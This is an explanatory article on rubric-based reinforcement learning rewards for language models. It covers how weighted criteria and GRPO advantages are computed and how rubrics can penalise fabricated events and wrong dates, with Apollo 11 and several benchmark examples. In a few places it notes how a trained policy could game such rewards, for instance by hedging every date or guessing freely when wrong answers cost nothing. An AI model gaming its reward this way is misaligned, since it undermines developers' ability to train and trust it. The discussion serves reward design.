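# Penalising invented facts and wrong dates in rubric-based rewards

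## How a rubric turns a long answer into a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that call for long, free-form answers. One model writes an answer, a second model checks it against a written list of criteria, and the result becomes the reward that training tries to raise. Developers use the method for medical advice, scientific explanation and other writing that they cannot mark against an answer key. Such writing can be thorough and well organised but still describe an event that never happened, give a wrong date or cite a source that does not exist. Whether the criteria can punish these falsehoods depends first on how the result of the check is turned into a number and how that number changes the model.

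For language models, a rubric is a list of criteria for the answer to one question, each weighted by importance. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the term to educational measurement, where a rubric replaces an unspoken sense of quality with explicit standards that different markers can apply in the same way. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion is called the grader.

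For each training question, the policy writes several answers, which differ because it picks words partly at random. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer, and a formula combines the marks into one number per answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of questions. The policy usually receives only the question, not the rubric, so it learns by trial and error which answers score well.

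### Why developers turned to rubrics

Reinforcement learning is simplest where a program can check the result. In mathematics the program compares the final number with the known one, and in coding it runs a set of tests. A program cannot check an account of a historical event this way, since two good accounts may hardly share a sentence. The older remedy was to collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a separate reward model to predict them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. As a middle course, they propose rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no checks, specific to each question, that a language model can apply. A check against a single known answer is then a rubric with one criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey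 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that with a rubric a developer can see why an answer scored as it did and choose which qualities count.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of the rubrics. They gave a strong model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a non-expert could check in isolation. The medical and scientific collections each hold about 20,000 questions. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric awards 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. It deducts 1 point if the answer gives the full calculated dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection. Such deductions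 are labelled "pitfall".

The method can compute a reward in two ways. Under explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of those judgments. Under implicit aggregation, the grader reads the answer alongside the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, but it has a drawback for penalising false statements, because the grader decides for each answer how much a fault lowers the rating instead of applying a penalty set in advance by the weights.

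Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader and sampling 16 answers per question. Compared with a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may reflect its biases as a grader. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, where the evaluation mostly compares option letters.

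A further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
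| A rubric by human experts | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone provides most of the improvement over bare rating, and the rubric adds about four points. Large developers have since adopted the approach. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trains on rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify and uses the policy network itself as the grader.

### From marks to a score

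Suppose that the question asks for an account of Apollo 11, the first crewed landing on the Moon, and that its rubric reads as follows:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the date of the landing as 20 July 1969 | +5 |
| Names the crew: Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins | +4 |
| Mentions the lunar samples that the crew brought back | +3 |
| Describes an event that did not happen | −5 |
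| Gives a wrong date | −3 |

The first three criteria are presence-based and reward an answer for containing something, while the last two are absence-based and deduct points for faults.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both kinds. For a single answer to a single question it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|}$$

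Here $R$ is the reward and $d$ is the number of criteria in the rubric. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, with absolute value $|w_k|$. The grader's mark $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights and adds points for required content. The second covers the criteria with negative weights and adds points for each fault the answer avoids. Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

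A mark of 1 on a negative criterion is therefore bad for the answer. The grading prompt in the same paper explains this, because a grader could easily take "met" to mean "good". Its example is a correct explanation of the seasons, judged against the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". The right mark is "not met", which the factor $(1-g_k)$ converts into points.

The weights in the Apollo rubric add up to 20. A perfect answer gets 5 + 4 + 3 points for its content and 5 + 3 for avoiding faults, so it scores 20/20, or 1. Suppose another answer is perfect except for a paragraph about a second moonwalk, when Armstrong and Aldrin made only one. If the grader notices, the answer loses the 5 points for avoiding invented events and scores 15/20, or 0.75.

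Some training methods combine the same points and deductions differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, subtract the deductions from the points earned and divide by the positive weights alone. The perfect answer still scores 12/12, but the one with the invented moonwalk falls to 7/12, or about 0.58. The two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale that are the same for every answer to the question, although the penalty looks heavier here. Training that compares standardised scores, as described below, removes both differences.

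*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives a procedure for HealthBench that also divides by the positive points, then clips any negative result to zero. With clipping, an Apollo answer that has none of the required content scores 0 whether or not it invents an event.

Any weighted sum also lets merits offset faults. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Focal Reward* that fixed weights can rank a polished answer first even when it misses a decisive requirement. The Apollo rubric has the same weakness. The answer with the invented moonwalk scores 15, while a short, truthful answer that gives only the landing date scores 13. The size of a deduction determines how much missing content it can outweigh.

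### From a score to a changed model

Training may encourage or discourage an answer that scores 0.75, depending on how the policy's other answers to the same question score. Gunjal, Mahmoud and their colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares the answers in a group, all written by the policy for the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group average instead, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains.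 GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

Zhang and colleagues note that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, with no attribution to individual criteria. Training therefore makes both the invented moonwalk and the correct landing date less likely if the answer containing them scores below the group average, and more likely if it scores above. The policy can separate the two only over many groups, in which correct dates appear both with and without inventions.

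GRPO compares the rewards of answers within a group, so a criterion on which they all receive the same mark provides no training signal. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happened in a training run on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with a four-billion-parameter policy. Every answer in the group satisfied the criterion in 35.69% of 122,768 observations, and no answer did in another 25.19%, so 60.88% of the observations provided no signal. Changing the criterion's weight does not help, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the differences unchanged. Likewise, a deduction for invented events has an effect only when the grader catches an invention in some of the group's answers but not in others. If all 16 answers describe a second moonwalk, they all lose the same 5 points and their ranking does not change.

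The Apollo rubric shows what the deductions contribute when the answers differ. This example assumes that the policy writes four answers, fewer than in practice, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The table gives each answer's score and advantage under the full rubric and under a version with only the three positive criteria.

| Answer | Full rubric | Advantage | No deductions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
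| Complete and correct | 20/20 | +1.37 | 12/12 | +0.94 |
| Complete, but invents a second moonwalk | 15/20 | −0.34 | 12/12 | +0.94 |
| Correct, but omits the lunar samples | 17/20 | +0.34 | 9/12 | −0.47 |
| Complete, but dates the landing to 24 July | 12/20 | −1.37 | 7/12 | −1.41 |

With the deductions, the answer with the invented moonwalk scores slightly below the group average of 0.80, so training makes it less likely. Without them, it ties with the perfect answer at 12/12. Its advantage is then positive, so training makes the whole answer more likely, including the false paragraph. Training makes the truthful answer that left out the samples more likely with the deductions and less likely without them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a design rule for GRPO that rewards should vary whenever answers differ in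 quality. The shortened rubric breaks this rule for every falsehood outside its three criteria.

Without the deductions, the wrong landing date still loses points because it fails the criterion that requires 20 July. But errors in details the rubric doesn't cover would lose nothing, so an answer that put the launch on 14 July instead of 16 July would score 12/12.

Some training rubrics have no deductions. In the data on which Mahmoud and colleagues trained their policies, every weight was positive, so the second sum in their formula was always zero. A rubric with only positive weights can still give false answers a lower score. It can award 5 points for "contains no invented event" instead of deducting 5 for an invented one, and the two Apollo answers still score 20/20 and 15/20. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls in this positive form when they compute the weighted sum. The HealthBench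 score was 37.2% whether they trained with or without pitfall criteria. They suspect that pitfalls written by a model are not specific enough to penalise bad answers much. The result is weak evidence about invented facts, because HealthBench measures the quality of medical answers in general, and many of the pitfalls, like the one about overcorrection, penalise an omission rather than a false statement.

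## What counts as an invented fact or a wrong date

The rubric for the Apollo 11 question deducts 5 points for an event that did not happen and 3 for a wrong date. To apply these deductions, a grader has to distinguish the two faults from each other and from other shortcomings.

A fabrication is a statement of an event, person, source or other thing that does not exist. A wrong detail is a false date, number, name or place attached to something real. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with the footballer Lionel Messi. An answer that gives his date of birth as 12 June 1987 instead of 24 June contains a wrong detail. One that refers to *The Messi Diaries* contains a fabrication, because nothing of that name exists. An editor can correct the date but has to delete the reference to the diaries.

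This repair test works only if the subject of the statement stays fixed. The paragraph about Apollo 11's invented second moonwalk would become true if an editor replaced Armstrong and Aldrin with Pete Conrad and Alan Bean, who walked on the Moon twice during Apollo 12. The error would then count as wrong names, for which the Apollo rubric has no deduction. But the question was about Apollo 11, which had only one moonwalk, so changing a name or date can't make the paragraph true of that mission.

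A fabrication can look like a wrong date. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions that tend to draw false answers from models, includes a question about the year the singers Mohammed Abdu and Umm Kulthum performed together. They never did, so any year is a fabrication. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition for systems that detect false answers, has a subtler example. Asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, a model answered 1945. He did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. This is a wrong detail about a real event, but a grader that checked only the year would pass it.

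People agree more often on whether a statement is false than on what kind of error it contains. Mishra and colleagues' annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on the error's exact type. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 4,000 Arabic answers and other annotators reviewed the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error and 0.80 on the detailed type. If a rubric weights fabrications and wrong details differently, some of this disagreement carries over into the reward.

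Three other shortcomings belong to neither class:

- **Omission.** An answer that never mentions Michael Collins is incomplete but not false. It loses coverage, the weighted share of the required content that it contains. An omission can still produce a falsehood: "the crew of Apollo 11 walked on the Moon" is wrong because Collins stayed in orbit. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, accordingly lists the omission of key details as a factual error when it leads to a false account.
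- **A true statement that nobody can confirm.** Mishra and colleagues' example is that Messi enjoys singing to his family in his free time. It may well be true, but no public record would settle it.
- **A departure from a supplied document.** If a user supplies a leaflet that dates the Moon landing to 1968, an answer that gives 1969 departs from the leaflet and is correct. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call agreement with the supplied text faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, and note that a statement can have either without the other.

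### Where published definitions conflict

Researchers usually call both invented facts and wrong dates "hallucinations", a loose term for false or unsupported model output. For instance, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts wholly fabricated knowledge and errors about time in a single category. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the field has too many definitions. Each one depends on what counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and what happens when sources disagree.

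Bekhouche and colleagues label a whole answer a hallucination even if its main point is right and only one supporting date is wrong. Alansari and Luqman label such an answer "no hallucination" and record the false passage separately.

In *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a set of 718 questions on Islamic law, whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on the rest of the answer. If every core element of the reference answer is present and correct, graders give full marks and never flag a hallucination, even if the answer has a minor error outside the core. If a core element is missing, the answer is only partly correct, and any invented detail makes it a hallucination. The same invention can therefore count against one answer but not against a more complete one. A deduction for false statements should not depend on completeness, though this rule may suit a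 measure of legal knowledge.

Definitions also differ on hedged errors. Suppose an answer reads "I'm not sure, but the landing may have been on 19 July". Alansari and Luqman class this as an ordinary error, not a hallucination, because the model does not present the date as fact. They still class a falsehood as a hallucination if it is introduced by a phrase such as "many people believe", since the model has not admitted doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also reserve the term for confident errors, arguing that an admission of doubt warns the reader to check. They audited 91 conference papers on hallucination and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 wanted to separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

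For a training reward, what an error is called matters less than how much is deducted for it. A hedged wrong date is still wrong, and if hedged dates were fully exempt, a policy could avoid the penalty by putting "possibly" in front of every date. A criterion can reasonably deduct less for a hedged error, but it has to specify how much less.

Conflicting rules can also end up in one dataset. Two of the four tasks in Halluscoring 2026 combine answers from HalluScore and HalluTruthQA-4K in the training data, although an answer with a partial error passes under HalluScore's guidelines and fails under HalluTruthQA-4K's. In the task on unseen questions, the winning system scored 94.13 on mixed development data and 77.17 on a test set drawn only from HalluScore (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to HalluScore's harder questions. The change of labelling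 rule may also have contributed, but the results do not separate the two effects.

Papers also disagree on the line between invented and unverifiable statements. Mishra and colleagues call a statement invented when a checker can establish that its central person or thing does not exist, and unverifiable when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. *HAD* almost reverses this, calling a statement a fabrication when nobody can verify it and a contradiction when established knowledge can directly refute it.

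*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) keeps Mishra and colleagues' distinction between invented and unverifiable statements. Its example of the first is an annual conference of dragons, and its example of the second is an undiscovered Van Gogh in somebody's basement. The distinction is harder to apply to model output, because models usually invent more plausible things, such as a conference of historians that never took place. *PFME* (2024) criticises the original categories as subjective and sorts errors by whether the evidence contradicts them or doesn't settle the matter. *FRED* (2025), which deals with financial text, merges invented, subjective and unverifiable statements into one class and has separate classes for errors of time and number.

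### Contradicted or merely unsupported

These disagreements arise because whether a statement is fabricated depends on the world, but a grader can only check it against evidence. Belikova and Rykov distinguish statements that the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. A criterion can then fail only the contradicted statements (the contradiction standard) or every statement the evidence doesn't support (the support standard). The two standards differ only on undetermined statements.

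| Statement about Apollo 11 | Evidence | Contradiction standard | Support standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landing was on 20 July 1969 (true) | Supports it | Pass | Pass |
| The landing was on 24 July 1969 (false) | Contradicts it | Fail | Fail |
| Collins telephoned an old teacher the week before launch (invented) | Silent | Pass | Fail |
| A small-town school held an assembly to watch the landing (true, but reported only in an undigitised local paper) | Silent | Pass | Fail |

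A wrong date usually falls in the second row, because documents about a well-known event usually give its date. In Bekhouche and colleagues' data, which come from a single nine-billion-parameter model, 58.9% of the false passages gave a wrong date, name, number or other value where the correct one is known, and only 11.1% were fabrications. For history questions, the share of wrong values rose to 79.8%. A contradiction standard with good evidence could therefore catch many such errors, but it would still miss a wrong date for an event that no available document dates.

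Invented events more often fall in the third row, since few sources record what did not happen. If a response invents a telephone call by Collins, for example, no biography will record that he didn't make it. Mishra and colleagues observe that a single reference can often correct a wrong name or date, while checking something fabricated requires searching several sources. Even a long search may find no mention of it.

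A claim's absence from the records is stronger evidence that it was invented when those records should be complete. Mission records list every moonwalk, so they contradict a claim that Apollo 11 had a second one, even if no record explicitly rules it out. The same reasoning applies to invented cabinet members or winners of an annual prize. It does not apply to private conversations, minor meetings or local ceremonies, where a plausible invention is hardest to expose.

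A grader that has only the evidence cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table. Any rule that uses only the three relations must therefore treat the invention and the obscure truth alike, and the choice of standard decides which mistake the grader makes. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, and the evidence supports 15, contradicts 1 and leaves 4 undetermined. If two of those four are false, the contradiction standard catches one of the three false statements, while the support standard catches all three but also fails two true ones. The support standard gets worse when more of the undetermined statements are true, as is likely for local history or any other subject with little coverage online.

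Neither standard works when the evidence itself is wrong. If the only retrieved document repeats a false date, both standards accept that date and count the correct one as an error.

### Claim, sentence or whole answer

The verdict also depends on how much text the grader judges at once. The sentence "Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 and brought back samples" can be split into five claims (single statements that a grader can check), with one for each man landing, one for the date and one for the samples. Only the claim about Collins is false, so factual precision, the share of claims that are correct or supported, is 80%. The sentence can also be split into two claims, that the three men landed on that date and that they brought back samples. The first claim is then false, and factual precision falls to 50%.

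Belikova and Rykov stress this dependence for every score based on claims. Judging each sentence avoids it because everyone divides a text into sentences in roughly the same way, but a failed sentence does not show which of its details was wrong. Verdicts on claims can be combined into a verdict on the sentence or the answer, but breaking down a verdict on the whole answer requires further checking.

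The strictest standard counts an answer as correct only if every claim in it is correct. Wang and colleagues tested MiMo, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on LongFact, a benchmark that calls for long factual answers. Before they trained it further, 84.7% of its claims were correct, but only 32.0% of its answers had no errors. The answers averaged 23.3 claims. If errors had fallen at random, only about 2% of answers of that length would have been wholly correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the answers.

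A strict unit also penalises longer answers more often, because they offer more chances for error. Bekhouche and colleagues found an error in 20.2% of answers of up to five words and in 56.1% of answers longer than 60 words, although the rate did not rise steadily in between.

GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, so a criterion that almost every answer fails gives the model very little to learn from. On FActScore, a benchmark of biographies, only 1.0% of MiMo's original answers were wholly correct. At that rate, at least 85% of groups of 16 would contain no passing answer, however the passes were spread over the questions. A criterion requiring a flawless biography would then give every answer in those groups the same mark.

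The deduction in the Apollo rubric has a milder form of this problem. It applies once if the answer describes any event that did not happen, so an answer with five invented events loses the same 5 points as an answer with one. The policy would gain no reward by removing four of the five. Deducting points for each false claim would reward those removals, but the penalty would then depend on how the grader splits the text into claims.

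### Hard cases for dates

A criterion such as "Gives a wrong date" must allow for correct sources that give different dates for the same event. Armstrong stepped onto the Moon at 10:56 p.m. on 20 July on the east coast of the United States, which was 2:56 a.m. on 21 July in universal time. A fair criterion for the moonwalk accepts both dates or specifies the time zone. The landing, more than six hours earlier, was on 20 July in both time zones, so its criterion needs no such allowance unless answers use the local time of a place like Tokyo, where it was already 21 July.

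Different calendars can cause a larger gap between correct dates for the same event. The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd on 25 October 1917 by the Julian calendar then used in Russia, and on 7 November by the Gregorian calendar. Either date should pass, unless the answer assigns it to the wrong calendar. For Islamic history, Bekhouche and colleagues likewise accept Hijri and Gregorian dates that refer to the same event.

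Conversion is less exact when only the year is known, because a Hijri year overlaps two Gregorian ones. The jurist al-Quduri died in the Hijri year 428, which ran from autumn 1036 to autumn 1037. He died in 1037, so an answer that gives 1036 is wrong, but a grader given only the Hijri year cannot detect the error.

Two acceptable dates can still produce a false interval. The tsar abdicated on 2 March 1917 by the Julian calendar, 237 days before the Bolsheviks took power on 7 November by the Gregorian calendar. Counting from 2 March to 7 November mixes the calendars and gives 250 days. Bekhouche and colleagues include wrong durations and wrong order among date errors, and a criterion should include them too so that it covers this mistake.

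Neither evidence standard works when historians disagree about a date. The traditional date for the eruption that buried Pompeii is 24 August 79, but an inscription that archaeologists found in 2018 points to October. A literal contradiction standard rejects both dates because each conflicts with some document, while the support standard accepts both, even if the answer presents one of them as beyond doubt. The criterion has to list the defensible dates and state whether an answer must mention the dispute.

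Approximate dates need a stated range. If the reference gives only "about 1450", a grader cannot know whether 1440 is close enough. An answer can also be less precise than the reference without being wrong. "In the late 1960s" is true of the Moon landing, and the missing precision should be scored under coverage. An answer can be too precise as well. The parish register records Shakespeare's baptism on 26 April 1564 but not his birth, so an answer that gives 23 April as an established birth date goes beyond the record. Bekhouche and colleagues class such cases as over-specific additions, separate from both wrong dates and fabrications. A support standard would probably still pass the answer, because many websites repeat the traditional birthday.

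A date without its year is incomplete rather than false. "The landing took place on 20 July" loses 5 points because the rubric requires the full date, but it should not also lose 3 for a wrong date. If the previous sentence places the mission in 1968, however, a reader will assume the landing was in 1968 too, and the date is wrong. A grader that sees only the isolated sentence would miss this error, so whoever splits the answer into claims has to carry the year over.

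## How criteria against false statements are written

A definition of a wrong date or an invented event is useful in training only once someone turns it into a criterion that a grader can mark as met or not met. The criterion's wording determines which false statements are penalised and how much the grader has to know to notice them.

### Three ways to word a criterion

A required fact names something true that the answer must contain, such as "Gives the date of the landing as 20 July 1969". A targeted prohibition names one particular falsehood, such as "Says that there was more than one moonwalk". A general prohibition names a class of falsehoods without listing its members, such as "Contains invented events". Each wording responds differently to the same Apollo 11 answers:

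| What the answer does | Required fact (20 July 1969) | Targeted prohibition (more than one moonwalk) | General prohibition (invented events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the landing to 24 July 1969 | Loses points | No effect | No effect |
| Gives no date for the landing | Loses points | No effect | No effect |
| Gives 20 July, then 24 July further down | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect |
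| Describes a second moonwalk | No effect | Loses points | Loses points if the grader knows there was only one |
| Invents a telephone call by Collins | No effect | No effect | Loses points if the grader recognises the invention |

A criterion that requires a fact is easy to grade because it states the fact, so the grader only has to compare the answer with it. But a wrong date scores the same as a missing one. With only the three positive criteria of the Apollo rubric, an answer that omits the date and an answer that gets it wrong both score 7/12. A policy that is unsure of the date therefore loses nothing by guessing, and gains 5 points whenever the guess is right. The full rubric also deducts points for a wrong date, so the answer that omits the date scores 15/20 and the one that gets it wrong scores 12/20.

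A criterion that requires a fact can also be met by an answer that contradicts itself. If an answer gives the correct date, 20 July 1969, in its opening and a wrong one later, a grader that reads the criterion literally will mark it as met. Adding "and no other date" to the criterion fixes this, but an answer with a wrong date still scores no lower than one that gives no date.

The targeted prohibition is just as easy to grade. The grader only has to check whether the answer describes more than one moonwalk, and doesn't need to know how many there were. But the criterion doesn't penalise any other invented facts.

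Only the general prohibition covers the telephone call, and to apply it the grader has to find every event in the answer and decide whether it happened. Gunjal and colleagues ask that a grader be able to apply each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge, and a general prohibition cannot meet that condition. They did test one, which required "correct information without factual errors, inaccuracies, or hallucinations", in a fixed rubric of four equally weighted criteria that they applied to every question. Training on this rubric worked less well than training on question-specific ones. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what each question requires and how answers to it typically fail.

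A rubric can combine a general prohibition and a specific one in a single criterion: "Describes an event that did not happen, such as a second moonwalk". Under the grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues use, an answer need not match every example after "such as" to meet a criterion, so the example alerts the grader to a likely error without excusing others. Using one criterion also prevents the double deduction that two separate prohibitions would cause for the same moonwalk.

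### Historians' penalties

The closest real counterpart to the Apollo rubric comes from history. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, present ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions about the examinations through which imperial China selected its officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions, the reference answers and 10,891 criteria, or about 27 per question. Most of the criteria reward content. A separate list of six penalties applies to every question:

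| Fault | Points |
|---|---|
| Invents a reference or a historical source | −5 |
| Misunderstands a historical term | −5 |
| Converts a Chinese era date wrongly | −3 |
| Quotes a classical text without a standard citation | −3 |
| Applies social theory mechanically or draws a poor analogy | −3 |
| Uses language too colloquial for academic writing | −1 |

Gao and colleagues score an answer by subtracting these deductions from the points it earns for content, dividing by the positive points available and setting any negative result to zero. The published point values average about 87 positive points per question, excluding questions that ask for an examination essay. An answer that earns 20 of these points scores 23%, and one invented reference lowers this to about 17%. An answer that earns 4 points falls to zero with one invented reference, and further penalties don't lower its score. This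 floor matters because scores on the benchmark are low. The best models scored below 30%, and Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, averaged 2.7%.

The penalty for era dates covers a well-defined kind of wrong detail. Chinese records count years from the start of a reign era, so the grader has to know when the era began and calculate the year from that. This is easy to get wrong. One of Gao and colleagues' own example questions equates the 46th year of the Qianlong era with 1749, but the era's first year was 1736, so its 46th was 1781.

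Narrow wording also leaves large gaps. The criterion against conversion errors does not cover a wrong Western year given without an era name, and the one against invented references does not cover an invented palace examination. The Apollo rubric penalises both invented events and plain wrong dates, but this list has no separate penalty for either. An answer with one of these faults may still lose points by failing a content criterion, but then it scores no worse than an answer that left the matter out.

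The essay questions include a prohibition that works well because its list is complete. The model writes as a candidate of a given reign, who had to avoid the characters in the emperors' names. The rubric for one such essay lists a dozen forbidden characters and deducts 60 points if the answer fails to replace them with a spelling in Latin letters. A grader only has to look for those characters.

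### Few errors, or errors that the grader missed

The six general penalties rarely applied. Gao and colleagues report penalty rates for 18 models in nine columns, and 147 of the 162 rates are 5% or lower. Three columns show 0.00 for every model. The highest rates, 29% for Llama-4-Scout and 28% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, are in the same column. Because the list has six penalties and the chart has nine columns, readers can't tell from the published figures how often the penalty for invented references applied.

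One possible reading is that the models seldom committed these faults. This is plausible for some of the penalties, since an answer that cites no books cannot invent one, and many questions do not call for converting an era date. But the rates are shares of all answers, including those in which the fault was not possible, so a fault could be common where it is possible and still have a low rate.

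The grader may instead have overlooked the faults. Gao and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 as grader after comparing six candidates with historians on 50 sampled cases. Its marks had an average correlation of 0.77 with the historians' (1 is perfect agreement). But this figure covers the whole rubric, in which content criteria far outnumber penalties. If faults are rare, a grader that never applied a penalty could still agree closely with the historians overall. Gao and colleagues give no separate figure for the penalties and don't describe any way for the grader to search for a suspicious title. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models, and a model that invents a plausible book may well accept it when grading.

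In their case studies, models tended to omit or make up specific details that a question called for, such as the names of punishments or the year in which an official title changed. Some models also described the institutions of one dynasty as those of another. These errors count against the first reading if it means that the models made few false statements of any kind. They do not establish the second reading, because several of them fall outside the six penalties, so a grader applying the list correctly would not have penalised them.

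The low deduction rates are therefore poor evidence that models rarely invent facts. Some deductions are probably missing because the list doesn't include the error, and others because the grader overlooked a listed error. Comparing the grader's decisions with historians' on the penalties alone would show how many deductions are missing for each reason.

### Criteria from law and medicine

Legal rubrics come closer to naming every kind of error. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tests AI agents that answer questions on Chinese law using search and other tools. It divides errors of legal substance into 19 classes and errors in the agent's procedure into another eight. Several of the substantive classes separate fabrications from wrong details. "Source fabrication" covers a statute or case that does not exist, and "fact fabrication" covers invented facts about the case at hand. "Period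 error" covers a wrong deadline or time limit, and "granularity error" covers a citation of the wrong paragraph of a real law.

The error classes become criteria in three steps. A legal expert verifies or writes the correct answer to a question. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then turns that answer into a checklist in which each item belongs to one error class. Finally, legal experts check every item and correct or remove the bad ones. A model grades an agent's work by giving a yes-or-no verdict on each item and marking the passage that contains the error. It uses seven prompts, each for one family of related errors, so that it never has to check for all 27 classes at once.

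This design avoids two weaknesses of the historians' list. Its checklist items include the correct deadline or statute because they come from a verified answer. One of its measures also divides the number of error classes found by the number that could apply to the question, so questions without a deadline do not make period errors look rare.

The grader found many more faults than in ProHist-Bench. Between 87.5% and 94.4% of the runs contained at least one substantive error, depending on the agent. Factors other than the wording may have contributed to the difference. Zhou and colleagues kept a closed-ended question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts, and their error classes include omissions and faulty reasoning as well as false statements. The count ignores repeated errors within a class, as the Apollo rubric does.

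Other legal criteria deduct points by degrees. In *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts divide the marks for a case analysis among its conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. One example concerns a couple who divorced on paper, kept living together and then disputed lottery winnings. The answer scored 10 out of 10 for its conclusion, 10 out of 20 for facts, 24 out of 30 for reasoning and 5 out of 20 for statutes. It lost 2 of the facts points for leaving out the motive for the divorce, and it lost statutes points because it cited one article of the Civil Code but missed another. Its total was 49 out of 80, while a grader without the rubric gave it 76.5.

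Graded deductions can take fewer points for a small fault than for a large one, which a yes-or-no criterion cannot do. But the faults in this example are mostly omissions. The answer got no points for the article it failed to cite, and none of the deductions shown would have taken more points if it had invented one instead. Such a scheme treats a fabrication like an omission unless it includes a separate deduction for fabrication.

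HealthBench subtracts points for undesirable content, using negative criteria written by physicians, and these deductions can outweigh everything an answer does well. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) reports HealthBench results for several open models that search the web, and one of them, ASearcher-Web-7B, averaged −13.0. A score this low shows that graders apply negative criteria when the rubric describes the fault for a particular conversation. It is weaker evidence about how they treat false statements, because the paper describes the negative criteria as marking harmful responses in general, and advice can do harm without being false.

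The pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* are narrower still. They make up 13.1% of the criteria in the medical collection and 14.5% in the scientific one, or roughly one per question. Gunjal and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the medical rubrics to begin every pitfall with either "Does not mention", which describes an omission, or "Recommends", which describes bad advice. Neither opening naturally fits a criterion that penalises an invented clinical trial or a wrong drug approval date.

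Pitfall criteria can also easily end up with the wrong sign. The medical pitfall about overcorrection describes a fault and has a weight of −1. A chemistry example from Gunjal and colleagues has the same weight but describes good behaviour: the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds settles how well boric acid dissolves. A grader that takes this literally marks the criterion as met for a correct answer, which then loses a point. Gunjal and colleagues reword pitfalls positively for the weighted sum, which avoids the problem if they do so consistently.

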